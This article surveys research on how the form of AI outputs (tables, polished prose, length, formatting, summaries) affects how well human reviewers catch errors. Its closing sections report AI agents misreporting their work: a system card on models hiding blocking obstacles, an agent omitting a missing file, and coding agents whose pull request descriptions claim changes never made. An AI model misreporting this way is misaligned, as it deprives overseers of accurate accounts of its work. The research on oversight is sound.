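# How the Form of an AI Output Affects Human Oversight

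## What a reviewer has to do, and how to measure how well it is done

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people examine what an AI system produces and then approve, correct or reject it. These reviewers usually see the system's output and rarely its internal computation. The output might be a summary of a long document, a change to a program, a spreadsheet, a mathematical argument or a log of the steps an automated agent took. The *form* of an output is the way it presents its content, and the same finding can usually take several forms. The choice of form matters for oversight if it changes how many mistakes reviewers notice or how much time and effort the review takes.

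Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give an invented case that makes the difference concrete. An AI research agent reports that a new method scores 58.1 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, against 52.3 for the older method that serves as the baseline. Delivered as a paragraph, the result is a sentence announcing a gain of 5.8 points, with the settings and logs scattered through the text and an appendix. Delivered as structured claims, each score stands next to the data behind it:

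| Claim | Score | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 58.1 | test |
| Baseline | 52.3 | test_v1 |
| Gain (depends on both lines above) | +5.8 | |

The gain is meaningless because the new method ran on the current test split (the part of a dataset that researchers set aside for testing) and the baseline ran on a stale or mismatched one. Both scores are accurate, so a conscientious reader of the paragraph may well rerun the new method, get 58.1 again and approve the report after using about 40 minutes of processor time. A reader of the table can see the mismatch by comparing two entries in the last column, which takes about three seconds in Qian and Ge's illustration.

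*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) offers an explanation of why prose hides such flaws. An argument is a graph in which claims depend on evidence, assumptions and one another, and writing it up means putting them in a single reading order. The writer reduces the dependencies to phrases such as "therefore" or "building on this" and leaves out obvious assumptions because listing them would be tedious. Anyone who wants to check the argument has to rebuild the graph first. Ma's is a position paper, and Qian and Ge's timings are illustrative, so neither shows how often real reviewers miss such a flaw. Also, the table revealed the mismatch only because somebody had decided in advance to include a column for test data.

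### Looking, recognising, acting

To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the place where it shows, recognise it as an error, and act on it by rejecting or correcting the output. The chance of a catch is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each measured only on the cases where the earlier steps succeeded. If a reviewer looks in the right place 90% of the time, recognises 70% of the errors there and acts on 95% of those recognised, the chance is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.60. About four errors in ten get through, even though no step fails more than 30% of the time. The benefit of improving a step depends on which one it is. Looking in the right place every time would raise the total only to about 0.67, while raising recognition to 90% would raise it to about 0.77.

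Splitting misses in this way comes from radiology. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They classed a miss as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if it rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer, reasoning that the radiologist had then registered the nodule but misjudged it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at or near most of the nodules they missed.

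With AI-written code, the weak step seems to come earlier, when the reviewer has to produce evidence that could expose a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a "silent" defect, meaning code that passed the supplied checks but broke a stated requirement. Of the 71 such tasks with a usable outcome, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 (about 49%). They recognised the defect in 30 of those (86%) and fixed it in 26 of those (87%). They fixed two more by other routes, so 39% of the 71 were fixed in total. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in all but six tasks, but in 23 they only did generic things such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect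 survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's own sense of having checked is therefore a poor measure of how well they checked.

Form can affect each step. Length, order and the distance between a claim and its evidence affect looking. Recognition depends more on whether the form puts two conflicting items side by side, as the table of scores does, or makes an omission visible as a gap. *Theoria* (2026) proposes writing out reasoning as a series of explicit changes of state, and predicts that this format will expose hidden premises and fabricated citations. It predicts no such advantage for arithmetic slips or misapplied theorems, since a wrong number is just as visible in prose. The prediction is sensible, but it has no support from studies with people so far. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*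 (2025), accuracy did not differ significantly between four explanation formats for any of nine error types, though the interactive formats tended to score somewhat higher.

How a reviewer can act on a doubt depends on the form of the output. A request for approval before every action makes objecting easy, but it can also lead to what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", in which users grow so used to confirmation prompts that they approve actions without scrutiny.

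The main technical forms place different demands on these steps. A *diff* shows the lines that a change adds to and removes from a set of files. It leads the reviewer to look at the change rather than at untouched code that the change may break. Programmers usually see a diff in a *pull request*, a proposed code change submitted for review with a written description. A *trace* records an agent's steps, with its explanations, tool calls and screenshots, and can be so long that looking takes the most effort. A *formal proof* is written in a language, such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. The computer takes over recognition inside the proof, but the reviewer still has to read the theorem and its definitions and decide whether they express what someone meant to prove.

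### Error rates and false alarms

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed outputs that reviewers catch. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of flawed outputs that they judge correct. The two rates add up to 100% if every output gets a verdict. A *false alarm* is the rejection of a correct output, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject.

Users of approved work care about how much of it is wrong, which none of these measures quite captures. If 20 of 100 outputs are flawed and reviewers raise false alarms on 10% of the correct ones, they approve 72 of the 80 correct outputs. If they detect half the flawed ones, they also approve the other 10, so 10 of the 82 approved outputs, about 12%, are flawed. If they detect 80% of the flawed ones, they approve only 4, and the share falls to 4 of 76, about 5%.

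| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flawed outputs approved | Correct outputs approved | Flawed share of approvals | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 72 | 12% | 8 |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 72 | 5% | 8 |
| 80% | 33% | 4 | 54 | 7% | 26 |

The last row is the reason to report false alarms at all. Those reviewers also catch 80% of the errors, but they have become no better at telling good work from bad. They have only grown more suspicious. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgments, separates the two with a measure of sensitivity, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to the checking of AI-assisted work:

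d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

H is the detection rate, FA is the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. Sensitivity is about 1.28 in the first and third rows and 2.12 in the second. The first and third rows differ in the *criterion*, the amount of doubt a reviewer needs before rejecting something.

When people judge a form, they can mistake seeing more errors for catching more real ones. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that the layout participants most often named as best for critical evaluation was also the one on which they most often saw errors that were not there. Counting only the real errors they caught would not have revealed these false alarms.

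Real detection rates can be near the bottom of the example's range. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 people with teaching experience an AI's scores for teaching videos. Some of the scores had been replaced with *planted errors*, which are mistakes that researchers insert on purpose so that they know how many there are to find. The raters caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct scores. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores two points off to 55% for scores four points off.

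False acceptance can also affect training. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve, or that a second model predicts they would approve. An error that raters accept can therefore earn the same reward as a correct answer.

Planted errors also distort the measurement, because experimenters tend to plant many of them and people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. Brunyé and colleagues cite laboratory work in which searchers found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 70% when only 1% did. Clinicians likewise missed more when researchers put identical cases into their ordinary workflow, where disease was rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), human labellers missed a smaller share of targets and raised more false alarms as targets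 became more common. A detection rate from a test in which half the outputs are wrong probably overstates the share of errors the same reviewers would catch in a system that is right 99% of the time.

### What a check costs

*Verification cost* is the time, skill and computation needed to decide whether an output is correct. Qian and Ge divide it into three parts. *Representation cost* is the effort of making an output checkable. For the mismatched splits, this means recording which data each score came from and keeping that record up to date. *Checking cost* is the effort of the check itself, which takes three seconds for the comparison or 40 minutes for the rerun. *Trust cost* is the effort of finding out how far to rely on the check. For example, two files can share a name but hold different data, so someone has to rule that out. Qian and Ge don't add the three together unless an evaluator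 has set a conversion between them in advance, because hours of engineering and seconds of reading have no common unit.

Ma points out that an author can record the structure of an argument once, whereas every reader of a prose version has to reconstruct it. The effort of checking also affects whether reviewers catch errors, because they try to save effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

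*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the tradeoff between checking time and missed errors, using an AI model to review a short financial brief in which nine lookups covered every line. It counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was 3%, while the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups. Checking less was rational given that false belief, and a form that makes work look more reliable than it is could lead a human reviewer to check less too.

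Splitting a large check into several small ones can catch more errors, but it can also reject more correct work. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves that each additional check gives both false and true claims another chance to fail. The paper compares two ways for a person to verify the product of two matrices with the same total effort. Multiplying everything out is an exact method, but the person may make mistakes, and under the paper's assumptions they accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five small randomised checks lower that limit to 3.3%, even though each one would pass a wrong product up to half the time when done perfectly. They also lower the guaranteed rate of accepting a correct product from 93.8% to 91.1%. The comparison depends on assumed figures for mental load. If the single large check carried half the assumed load,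 it would also meet both of the paper's error targets.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

A comparison of two output forms isolates the effect of form only if the content, the errors, the time allowed, the tools and the reviewers' skill stay the same. If reviewers catch 40% of errors in one experiment that used prose and 60% in another that used tables, the gap could come from the form or from any other difference between the experiments.

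Differences in task, reviewer skill and time can easily hide an effect of form. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects depending on the task, with the same interface throughout. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven members. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), so a stricter time limit alone might have lowered the rate.

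Detection rates need careful comparison when the AI systems differ, because one system's errors may be harder to see than another's. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked pairs of different individuals that face recognition software had wrongly matched. At its strictest setting, the software made fewer of these mistakes, but reviewers' detection rate was less than half the rate at looser settings because the remaining mistakes were harder to see. Comparing an old system's summaries with a new system's tables would raise the same problem.

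Content is the hardest thing to hold constant, because changing the form of an output usually adds or drops information. If the paragraph about the 5.8-point gain never mentioned the test splits, reviewers would do better with the table because it contained more information, and we would learn little about the effect of using a table. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping a recommendation and its evidence identical and varying only the labels on the evidence and the account of how the assistant had checked its work. The reviewers were AI models. Detection stayed above 99%, but in the most susceptible model the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed.

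*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested how the order of files affects code review. All 106 participants reviewed the same five-file change with the same two bugs, and the only difference was which buggy file came first and which came last. When the file with an unhandled boundary case came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found the bug; when it came last, 18 of 50 did. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, 26 of 50 found it when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that chance could easily produce. The size of the effect therefore depended on which bug the reviewers had to find.

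## Why polished prose gets less scrutiny

How polished a piece of writing is can change how closely reviewers read it. Psychologists explain this partly through *processing fluency*, which is how easy a text feels to read and take in, regardless of whether it is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists properties that affect this ease, such as contrast with the background, legible handwriting and print, clear sound and a speaker's familiar accent. Readers feel the ease but seldom trace it to its cause, and instead attribute it to whatever they are judging. They take the same feeling as a sign that a claim is true, that the author is competent or that a draft is finished, depending on which question they have in mind.

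People have some reason to trust claims that feel easy to process. Familiar claims are easier to process than new ones, and may well be true more often. The feeling of ease misleads people when it comes from something unrelated to truth, such as a clear font.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read by changing their colour. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 true and false statements about famous and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. The students called statements in red or blue, which stood out, true more often than chance would predict, while their judgments of statements in the paler green, yellow or light blue stayed at chance. Colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so the more readable colours made the students readier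 to accept true and false statements alike, which in signal detection terms is a change of criterion. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. By comparison, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies and put the effect of having seen a statement before at 0.49.

In the *Moses illusion*, people miss an error even though they know enough to catch it. If a question asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. People also miss the error when a question about the famous line spoken on the moon names Louis Armstrong instead of Neil Armstrong. Those who answer that question read the name correctly but fail to recognise it as wrong, because it fits the rest of the sentence well enough. An AI-written report can contain the same kind of error, such as a related but incorrect drug name in an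 otherwise familiar sentence.

The task people think they are doing seems to matter too. Erickson and Mattson, who first documented the illusion in 1981, found that people fell for about 52% of such questions, but only about 27% of similar sentences they had to mark true or false. The two experiments also displayed the sentences differently, so the instruction to verify may not explain the whole difference.

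Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, reported that more people noticed a wrong name in a question when the font was hard to read. The hard-to-read font also lowered the share of correct answers to a question that contained no error. Song and Schwarz attributed both effects to people relying less on the first answer that came to mind. A reviewer who reacted to difficult text this way would catch more errors but also reject more correct work.

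### Hard-to-read fonts and harder thinking

Findings like these suggested a simple remedy, making text harder to read so that people would think harder about it. The best-known evidence came from a 2007 study in which Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Students who received the puzzles in small grey italics solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for students who received them in a normal font.

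Later experiments have not reproduced the result. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, none of which found a significant improvement. The 3,657 people who read a normal font solved 1.43 puzzles on average, and the 3,710 who read a difficult one solved 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which is consistent with at most a tiny benefit.

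Meyer and colleagues also traced the original effect to a single puzzle. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting wrong answer is 100. Of the 20 students who read the puzzle in the difficult font, 16 solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 who read it in the normal font. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-font group had probably done unusually badly. In the four experiments that recorded times, people who read the difficult font took slightly longer (53 seconds against 50) but did no better.

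The Moses result also failed to replicate when the same researchers put the question to 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. 69% answered "two" with the normal font and 66% with the difficult font, a difference that chance could easily produce. This was not an exact repetition, because Song and Schwarz had warned their participants to look out for malformed questions. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit for either kind of problem, whatever the participants' skill with numbers.

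Ease of reading can therefore make people somewhat more likely to believe a short statement, but there is little evidence that difficulty makes them reason better. Printing an AI's output in a hard-to-read typeface would mostly slow reviewers down. These experiments also changed only how a few lines of text looked. Researchers have to vary the writing itself to learn whether good prose hides a document's flaws from reviewers.

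### One proposal in three versions

In an experiment published in 2026, researchers at Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, wrote a proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk by building a self-help website. They planted two flaws in it. The proposal had no plan for directing employees to the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the reduction in requests. The researchers recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and kept 903 after removing suspicious responses. They randomly gave each person a rough version, a version polished with AI, or the polished version labeled "Status: Early Draft" with an explicit request for feedback. Such polishing corrects grammar, adds formatting and replaces plain words with business language.

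Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough one to flag the missing adoption plan, 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success, and 18% less willing to give feedback. They were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised. Labelling the polished version "Early Draft" almost removed the effect. The share of readers who saw the document as final fell from 37% to 21%, and they became as willing to criticise it as readers of the rough version. With the label, 69% still rated the author's effort as high, compared with 64% without it.

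People spent 62% more time reviewing the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so ease of reading can't be the whole explanation. The slower pace would add only about 45% to the reading time of a fixed text, so the polished version may also have been longer or taken longer to comment on. It seems more likely that people treated polish as a sign of finished work. A colleague who has tidied a document has usually thought it through, and may not welcome objections to its basic idea. The label and the request for feedback corrected that impression without changing the proposal, and reviewers went back to flagging the flaws, so the flaws could still be seen in polished text. Polish had affected either whether people looked for flaws or whether they mentioned them. The experiment cannot show which, and it cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the request.

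Experience seems to protect people from being misled by polish, presumably because managers have read many tidy proposals that turned out to be bad. Polish made no meaningful difference to how often managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws, but entry-level employees and people under 30 found them much less often when the writing was polished.

The experiment has several limits. Atlassian's article gives only relative percentages, without detection rates, so a 22% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%. An AI model, not a person, decided from each written response whether the reviewer had flagged a flaw. Every version contained both flaws, so we cannot know whether polish also reduced false alarms. The study also comes from one company and covers one document, with two flaws that call for business sense more than close reading. However, the underlying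 proposal was the same in every version, which makes the experiment better evidence about form than most comparisons of AI outputs.

### When polish costs nothing

Polished prose used to take effort, so readers could reasonably treat it as a sign of careful work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that a hastily conceived study with thin results can now have clean figures, properly formatted references and prose as confident as that of a real contribution. Reviewers lose a cue that once helped them decide how closely to read. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) adds that developers train models towards what readers prefer, which favours fluent, confident writing even when the content is wrong.

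In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts could spot false information in polished prose. They showed 81 people short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained fabrications, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk. Both kinds had similar length and scholarly tone. Without any other cue, people rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 out of 10 for truth on average and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant explained that the texts seemed "believable and well written".

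The result fits the idea that readers fall back on style when they can't judge substance, but doesn't prove it. Every summary was fluent, so there was no comparison with clumsy prose, and people who know nothing about the chemistry of matcha might do equally badly with that. The accurate and invented summaries shown without a cue also differed in topic, since the accurate one was always about quantum computing and the invented ones were about silk or matcha.

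### Long answers and confident answers

The evidence on length is better, because researchers have varied it while keeping the question and the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct, based only on the model's explanation. In the experiments that varied the wording, 179 people saw explanations at three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The briefest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about 9 words. Each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine styles.

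People trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that people rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence, and a statistical test moderately favoured no difference between them. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. People who saw the models' default explanations scored only about 0.6, so those explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

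Confident wording also raised trust, which can be useful when the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's internal probability by keeping only the responses that said "I am not sure" when that probability was low or "I am sure" when it was high. People's trust then tracked the accuracy of the answers more closely. Wording that sounds equally certain about everything doesn't provide this benefit.

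These experiments measured participants' impressions more than their checking. Most participants lacked the knowledge to test the reasoning, and those who judged answers to trivia questions were told not to look anything up. A specialist with time and sources might well use a longer explanation to find an error that would not be visible in a one-line answer.

Votes on Chatbot Arena point the same way. On this website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much of the ranking was due to style by adding a term to the usual model of who wins:

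P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in a style feature, such as length, and γ is the weight that voters give to that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability. LMSYS divided each style difference by the sum of the two values, then normalised the result. Because of the division, 20 extra words count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

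In LMSYS's analysis, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the normalised differences are in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally strong model's answer about 56% of the time. An answer with the same advantage in lists would win about 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. Adjusting for all four features dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

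Voters also respond to tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis of the same kind, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

None of this proves that voters are making a mistake. Both analyses are observational, and a longer answer may win because it contains more useful material. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes attempts to remove the link between length and reward from models that predict human preferences. The methods lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. A reviewer who learned to distrust all long answers could likewise reject a longer answer that is better.

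AI judges are also biased toward longer text. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversation, reports a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in AI judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

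A preference for longer answers also doesn't show that people miss the errors in them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji examined errors more directly by having crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reviewer with those priorities would focus on length and grammar, which polishing can fix, and be more lenient about the factual errors that remain.

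### When formatting helps a check

The small weights for headings, lists and bold type reflect what voters like. There is much less evidence on whether such formatting helps people find mistakes. *FMBench* (2026), which tests how well models format their output, relies on automatic scores and lists studies of readability and trust as future work.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* has the most direct comparison. Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They then planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in the solutions to one problem, shown in every format in random order.

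| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct versions | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

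Participants' favourite format was a plan followed by its solution, but with it they located little more than half the errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms as with plain steps. They may have approved a sensible plan and then assumed that the steps carried it out. Planning and templates made the organisation of an argument slightly easier to see, with 60% and 64% of responses identifying a change of approach, compared with 58% for plain steps. However, participants agreed less about which step led most directly to the answer.

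The gap between plain steps and plans is large, but the experiment was small. The rates for located errors and false alarms are each based on fewer than 50 judgments. Each format came from its own prompt, so length, wording and detail varied along with structure. Only subproblems and templates had errors planted in factual questions, so their mix of errors differed from that of the other formats. Unlike ordinary reviewers, participants also saw six solutions to one problem, and noticing where the solutions differed could have helped them.

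A display of evidence can look rigorous without being so. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested a sidebar that listed sources and a count of verified claims, such as "5/5". With it, people rated accurate summaries 8.08 and invented ones 3.93, by far the widest gap in the experiment. But the researchers had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right. When they tried their automatic version on 200 AI-generated answers, its score was close to chance at separating false answers from the rest (0.535, where 0.5 is chance). A product built on that score could show an equally authoritative sidebar next to a false summary.

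Formatting is more likely to help when it shows a relation that the reviewer has to check. If the Atlassian proposal had a bullet reading "monthly visits to the site" under the heading "Measuring success", a reader would find the expected section and it would look complete. Bullets can also leave out the words "because" and "unless", which in prose at least hint at how one point depends on another. A two-column table with "fewer help-desk requests" under "Goal" and "visits to the site" under "Measure" would put the mismatch on one line, and an empty row for "How employees will find the site" would expose the other flaw. Atlassian did not test such a version. The author would also have to know which rows to include, and an author who thought to add a row for adoption would probably have written a plan for it.

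## What a summary leaves out and how readers can check it against its sources

A summary is useful because it leaves out most of its source. The reader depends on the writer's choice of what to keep and usually cannot see what the writer left out. A reviewer of an AI-written summary has to check for three kinds of error. A *false statement* gets the facts wrong. An *unsupported statement* has no basis in the source, although it may be true. An *omission* is information in the source that the reader needed but the summary left out.

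*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives an example of an unsupported statement in an AI-written summary of a deposition, the record of a witness's sworn testimony before a trial. The summary referred to a "life insurance policy" worth $10 million. The testimony supported the amount but did not mention life insurance. Suppose the summary had also dated the policy 31 April and left out the witness's later admission that she had never seen it. A careful reader would notice the wrong date without opening the transcript, because April has 30 days. The same reader would probably not notice that "life insurance" was unsupported, since the words fit the sentence and conflict with nothing else in it. The reader could not detect the missing admission from the summary alone, because every remaining sentence could be accurate.

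A reader can catch a false statement by reading a summary closely only if the statement conflicts with something else in the summary or with something the reader already knows. If a summary gave a date as 31 March instead of the correct 13 March, it would look fine. Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing in the summary marks where they are.

A statement can be both unsupported and false, as "life insurance" would be if the policy insured a ship. A statement can also be fully supported by the source and still be false because the witness was mistaken, and checking it against the transcript would not reveal the mistake.

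The effort of checking differs just as much. A reader can confirm a claim by finding one passage that supports it. Showing that no passage supports it, or that something important is missing, can mean reading the whole source, which people ask for a summary to avoid. The nine transcripts that Farzi and colleagues used averaged about 3,760 lines, or roughly 150 pages at the usual 25 lines a page.

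### Doctors who review AI-drafted replies

Expert knowledge should at least help readers catch false statements. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation, which PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians edited these out before "sending" the replies.

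The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that most of the physicians missed serious mistakes. Overall, they missed about two-thirds of the errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of them sent the flawed reply unchanged. That leaves roughly a quarter of cases in which a physician edited the draft but did not fix the error. An edit is therefore weaker evidence of checking than it seems.

The detection rate in a clinic could be lower or higher than one in three. Errors were common in the simulation (4 of 18 drafts), which probably helped the physicians find them. However, these were not the physicians' own patients, and a doctor who knows a patient might notice at once that a reply doesn't fit. The study also had no group that received the same information in another form, so it gives no estimate of how much a different presentation would help.

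Experience with real patient messages is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent, and the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Researchers often tracked how much of a draft the clinician changed, but as the simulation shows, that measure can look good even when clinicians miss errors.

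Dartmouth researchers drew on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and built a tool that compares AI replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than they would have spent writing the reply, according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If so, a busy doctor saves time with AI drafts mainly by checking them less.

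### Agents' reports on their own work

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report summarizing work that nobody watched. The report's sources are the agent's trace and the files it changed, and the reader may have opened neither. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up sales from three regional spreadsheets, but one file is missing. The agent adds up the other two and reports, "I have totalled the regional sales data." The sentence is defensible, but a reader will assume the total covers all three regions.

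In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether they behave as intended. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

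OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is anything that stops a task. The word "deception" suggests that the model hides the obstacle rather than losing track of it or judging it unimportant. This distinction matters a great deal to anyone training the model, but less to someone reading the model's report, who sees the same sentence in each case.

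The large improvement from added instructions suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacle but by default didn't. People who run the same models through other software may not get this improvement, because it depends on the instructions. Even with the instructions, when a report mentions no obstacle, the agent may still have met one. If an agent meets an obstacle in 10 tasks out of 100 and fails to report it in 3 of them, 93 reports will mention no obstacle, and about 3% of those will come from tasks that had one. Cutting the unreported cases from 3 to 1 would lower that share to about 1%, but readers still couldn't tell which report was incomplete.

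### Pull request descriptions and the code

Software offers an unusual chance to compare reports with the work itself on a large scale. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, keeps both the description of a pull request and the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the two for 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

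s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

The scope term reflects whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The files term reflects whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The task term reflects whether the description's wording fits the type of job, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 mismatches (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

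The real rate is probably higher. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, they found that the score had detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, and that 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. Applying both figures to the full set gives about 2.4%, but this is a rough correction because the hand-labelled sample was not random. The score also doesn't measure whether individual sentences are true. If a description says that a function now rejects negative numbers and it doesn't, the score can still be high as long as the right kinds of file changed.

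The researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests into eight types. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated how much had changed, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text. To catch a false claim, a reviewer has to notice that the change is missing from the diff. An understated change is left out of the description but visible to anyone who reads the whole diff, which is difficult when the code change is large.

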